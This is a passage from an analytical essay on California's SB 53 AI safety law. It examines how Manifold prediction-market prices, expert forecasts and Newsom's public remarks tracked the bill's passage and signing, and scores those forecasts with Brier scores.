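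OpenAI later became much more enthusiastic about state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) credited California with establishing the "core disclosure framework" and urged other states to pass matching laws until there was a national one. His list of essential elements included independent audits, a requirement that was removed from SB 53 in September 2025.

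## How did the odds on SB 53 move, and how good were they?

Newsom faced much less open opposition from AI companies in 2025 than in 2024, so a signature should have looked more likely. It is hard to tell whether Manifold's traders thought so, because no price from before the signing survives for any Manifold question that named SB 53. The only surviving records are a few stored copies of the broader question, on whether California would pass an AI safety bill in 2025, and some forecasts that observers gave to reporters.

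The price in those copies barely moved. It was 51% at the end of January, 47% in the June copy and 52% in the September copy. But a price may be older than the copy that shows it. Another copy, stored on 13 October, still shows an open market at 52%, nine days after the question resolved YES. The September copy is probably out of date as well, because the page for another Manifold market, *Will there be a NY State AI Safety bill in 2025?*, already listed the California question at 52% in a copy stored on 16 August. The last recorded price is therefore probably at least four weeks older than the Legislature's final vote.

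The table sets the surviving prices beside the bill's progress, for which the dates come mostly from LegiScan.

| Date in 2025 | News | Manifold price, broader question |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
| 31 January | | 51%, 10 traders |
| 28 May | Senate passes an early version, 37 to 0 | |
| 8 June | | 47%, 12 traders |
| 16 August | | 52% |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill, 11 to 1 | |
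| Early September | Dean Ball puts a signature by the end of the month at roughly 75% | |
| 12 September | Assembly passes the final version, 59 to 7 | |
| 13 September | Senate agrees, 29 to 8 | 52%, 13 traders, probably an old price |
| 23 September | The bill reaches Newsom | |
| 24 September | Newsom praises an unnamed bill on his desk | No price survives |
| 29 September | Newsom signs SB 53 | No price survives |
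| 4 October | | Closes with YES, 17 traders |

### Why a price of 52% says little

Between the June page and the next one, the California question rose from 47% to 52%, probably because of a single bet. It gained one trader and exactly Ṁ100 in bets over that period, a tenth of the mana that Manifold gives every new user. A price near 50% can mean that hardly anyone has bet, or that well-informed traders see good arguments on both sides.

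Other questions had similar prices with even less betting. Manifold's *Will California's AI training data transparency law go into effect in 2026?* also stood at 52%, with one trader and Ṁ5 in bets. The question about Congress overriding SB 53 stood at 50%. A trader had bought Ṁ20 of NO because the description seemed to set a deadline at the end of 2026, but sold the shares after the creator said this was a mistake in AI-generated text and offered to refund any loss. The remaining 50% price probably didn't reflect anyone's view of what Congress would do.

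Even in a busy market, a price of 52% would have reflected both the chance that the Legislature would pass a suitable bill and the chance that Newsom would sign it. If traders had put the chance of a signature at the base rate of 82% once a bill reached him, the price would imply a 63% chance that one would reach him (0.52 / 0.82 = 0.63). If they had instead been 90% sure that a bill would reach him, the same price would imply a 58% chance that he would sign it. Nobody can tell from the price which of these the traders believed, or whether they had thought about it.

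Traders had bet a total of Ṁ1,307 when the price was 52%, the last price on record. After the question closed, Manifold listed the total as Ṁ5,700. More than three-quarters of the betting therefore came after that last recorded price, and it may well have pushed the price up sharply. Some of it may also have come after Newsom signed, when buying YES carried almost no risk. The most successful trader made Ṁ417.

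Manifold questions on other state AI bills drew more betting. The question on the status of New York's RAISE Act drew 37 traders and Ṁ140,000 in bets, about 25 times the amount bet on the 2025 California question. The three-way question on SB 1047 in 2024 had 35 traders and Ṁ23,000 in bets more than a week before the veto. The 2025 California question may have attracted so few people partly because its title named no bill.

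### How traders reasoned about similar bills

The stored copies of the California question show no comments, but a trader on the New York question pointed out that the RAISE Act had passed 119 to 22 in one chamber and 58 to 1 in the other. The trader thought this put the chance of a signature above 50% and "definitely above 36", which was presumably the price at the time. The New York price rose from 24% in the June copy to 63% in the August one.

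The same reasoning would have favored SB 53, which passed both chambers easily. It would also have favored SB 1047, which passed the Senate 30 to 9, almost exactly the same margin as SB 53. The bills differed more in the Assembly, where 89% of voting members supported SB 53 and 75% supported SB 1047. A lopsided vote is some evidence that a bill has few opponents, but Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 had shown that he might still reject such a bill.

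On Manifold's question about five trans rights bills, one user started from Newsom's veto rate, which they put at about 20%, but thought he would be harsher on these bills to win votes for a 2028 presidential bid. If each bill had independently had an 82% chance of becoming law, there would have been a 37% chance that all five did (0.82 to the fifth power), but the market price was 10%. This suggests that traders were willing to expect more vetoes than the base rate implied when Newsom's ambitions seemed to give him a reason for them, though a single Ṁ300 bet on NO made up two-thirds of all the mana traded.

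### The case for and against a signature

In late August, it was still uncertain whether SB 53 would reach Newsom. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was still negotiating with the bill's opponents before the Appropriations Committee vote, while also trying to persuade the governor.

After the committee approved the bill, Transformer wrote that the case for Newsom signing it looked strong on paper. SB 53 drew on his working group's report and left out the most controversial part of SB 1047, its liability rules. Polls suggested that most of his Democratic constituents didn't trust AI developers to regulate themselves, so signing could raise his national profile as someone willing to take on large technology companies. His wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, also publicly supported AI regulation.

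Transformer's reasons for doubting that Newsom would sign were the tech industry's money and the chance that allies such as Ron Conway would persuade him that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had already vetoed. The texts of the two bills gave that comparison little support, but it could still have persuaded Newsom if he wanted a reason to refuse.

Newsom's presidential ambitions were a poor guide, because observers used them to argue for both outcomes. In 2024, traders had cited them as a reason to expect a veto, but Transformer saw an advantage in signing SB 53. CalMatters (2025) asked whether he might veto more bills than before, to distance himself from contentious liberal policies and look more moderate. That would matter for SB 53 only if a transparency law for a few very large companies counted as one of those policies, which seems doubtful given the polls.

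Dean Ball, who had recently left a job as a White House AI adviser, gave the only precise forecast that survives from those weeks. He told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 into law by the end of September.

Ball's prediction was more demanding than it looks, because the Assembly had not yet voted and Newsom's deadline fell in mid-October, so the forecast could fail even if Newsom signed. If Ball was 95% sure that the Legislature would pass the bill, he must have thought Newsom was at least 79% likely to then sign it (0.75 / 0.95). That estimate was probably close to or above the 82% base rate, so he probably did not think that the bill's powerful opponents made a veto much more likely than usual.

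### From passage to signature

LegiScan's history of the bill confirms that the final vote on SB 53 was on 13 September, not 17 September as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. The Center thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 than he had been to sign SB 1047, because SB 53 required only transparency and followed the working group's advice.

The outcome still looked uncertain. On 18 September, Bloomberg Government described Newsom as facing a dilemma between protecting Silicon Valley's dominance in AI and accepting legislators' attempts to limit the technology's harms. On 23 September, the day the bill reached him, TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported that Ball saw a strong chance of a signature. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation, and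 that SB 53 was "a step in that direction". Meta said this while a veto was still possible, so it is better evidence of the company's attitude than its praise after the signing.

The best clue came on 24 September, when Newsom, appearing with former president Bill Clinton at a conference in New York, said that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance" and that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry". According to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025), he did not say which bill he meant, and his office declined to clarify.

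News outlets differed in how confidently they interpreted the remark. Russell's Sacramento Bee story, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom says he will sign AI regulation*, reported it as a promise to sign SB 53. GovTech's *Newsom Vows to Sign AI Bill, Other Tech Bills Await Action* also called it a promise, but noted that Newsom had not named the bill. GovTech updated the story to clarify what he had said, according to an editor's note. The words both outlets quote express approval but contain no explicit promise.

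SB 53 was the most natural reading of Newsom's remarks, although the Legislature had sent him 11 bills related to AI, by the count in MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). Another of those bills would require employers to tell job applicants when they used automated systems to make decisions about them. SB 53 had reached his desk the previous afternoon, and Wiener had changed it substantially in response to industry complaints. Newsom also called California an "innovator in the absence of federal leadership" and contrasted its approach with what he described as the Trump administration's "let it rip" attitude. Those comments fit a first-in-the-nation law on frontier models better than a rule about hiring software.

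Newsom's New York remark should have made a well-informed trader much more confident that he would sign. His Dreamforce remarks in 2024 had shifted Polymarket's odds toward a veto by a factor of about 3.4. A trader who started at 82% in 2025 (odds of about 4.6 to 1) and applied the same factor toward signing would have reached 94% (odds of 15.5 to 1). That estimate is probably too low, because "strikes the right balance" is a much clearer signal than a worry about a "chilling effect", even allowing for the doubt about which bill he meant.

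Wiener had also said he was confident of a signature after the bill "sailed through the Legislature", according to Russell. That deserved less weight because a bill's author has a reason to sound confident, and Wiener's previous bill had also passed by a wide margin.

Newsom signed SB 53 five days after the New York event. In his signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, he wrote that the law would improve the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. He also partly accepted the industry's complaint about conflicting laws, writing that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, further action would be needed to align the two sets of rules. MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025) counted 10 AI-related bills still awaiting his decision that week, so SB 53 seems to have been the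 first of the 11 he decided.

### How the forecasts scored

The forecasts can be compared using Brier scores, where lower is better. The 2024 base rate, a Newsom veto rate of about 15%, comes from the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* The 23% comes from Manifold's three-way question.

| Forecast | Chance given to YES | Outcome | Calculation | Brier score |
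|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's broader question, by mid-August 2025 | 52% | YES | (1 − 0.52)² | 0.23 |
| Ball, early September 2025 | 75% | YES | (1 − 0.75)² | 0.06 |
| Base rate, 2025 | 82% | YES | (1 − 0.82)² | 0.03 |
| Manifold on SB 1047, around 20 September 2024 | 23% | NO | 0.23² | 0.05 |
| Base rate, 2024 | 85% | NO | 0.85² | 0.72 |

The base rate did best in 2025 but very badly in 2024. Its average Brier score over the two years is about 0.38, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

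That comparison puts the base rate at a disadvantage. With one signature and one veto, anyone who gives the same probability f both times has an average score of ((1 − f)² + f²) / 2, which is never below the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. Across all the bills from the end of a session, with 18% of them vetoed, a constant forecast of 82% would score about 0.15. Even if the base rates had been exactly right for these two bills, there would still have been a 30% chance of at least one veto. The veto of SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence against using base rates in general, but better evidence against using them alone for a bill that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi had all opposed.

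Manifold's average score over the two years is 0.14, but it combines prices from very different moments. The 2024 price came about nine days before the veto, when traders had already heard Newsom's doubts. The 2025 price came at least six weeks before the signature, when the bill still had to pass the Legislature, and was for a question that another AI bill might have satisfied. Manifold's price on SB 1047 had been near 50% before Dreamforce, which would have scored about 0.25. Using that price for 2024 would raise Manifold's average to 0.24, hardly better than a coin flip.

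Ball's score also depended on timing. Newsom signed one day before the end of September. If Newsom had waited until 1 October, Ball's forecast would have scored 0.56 instead of 0.06, even though Ball would have been just as right about the governor's intentions.
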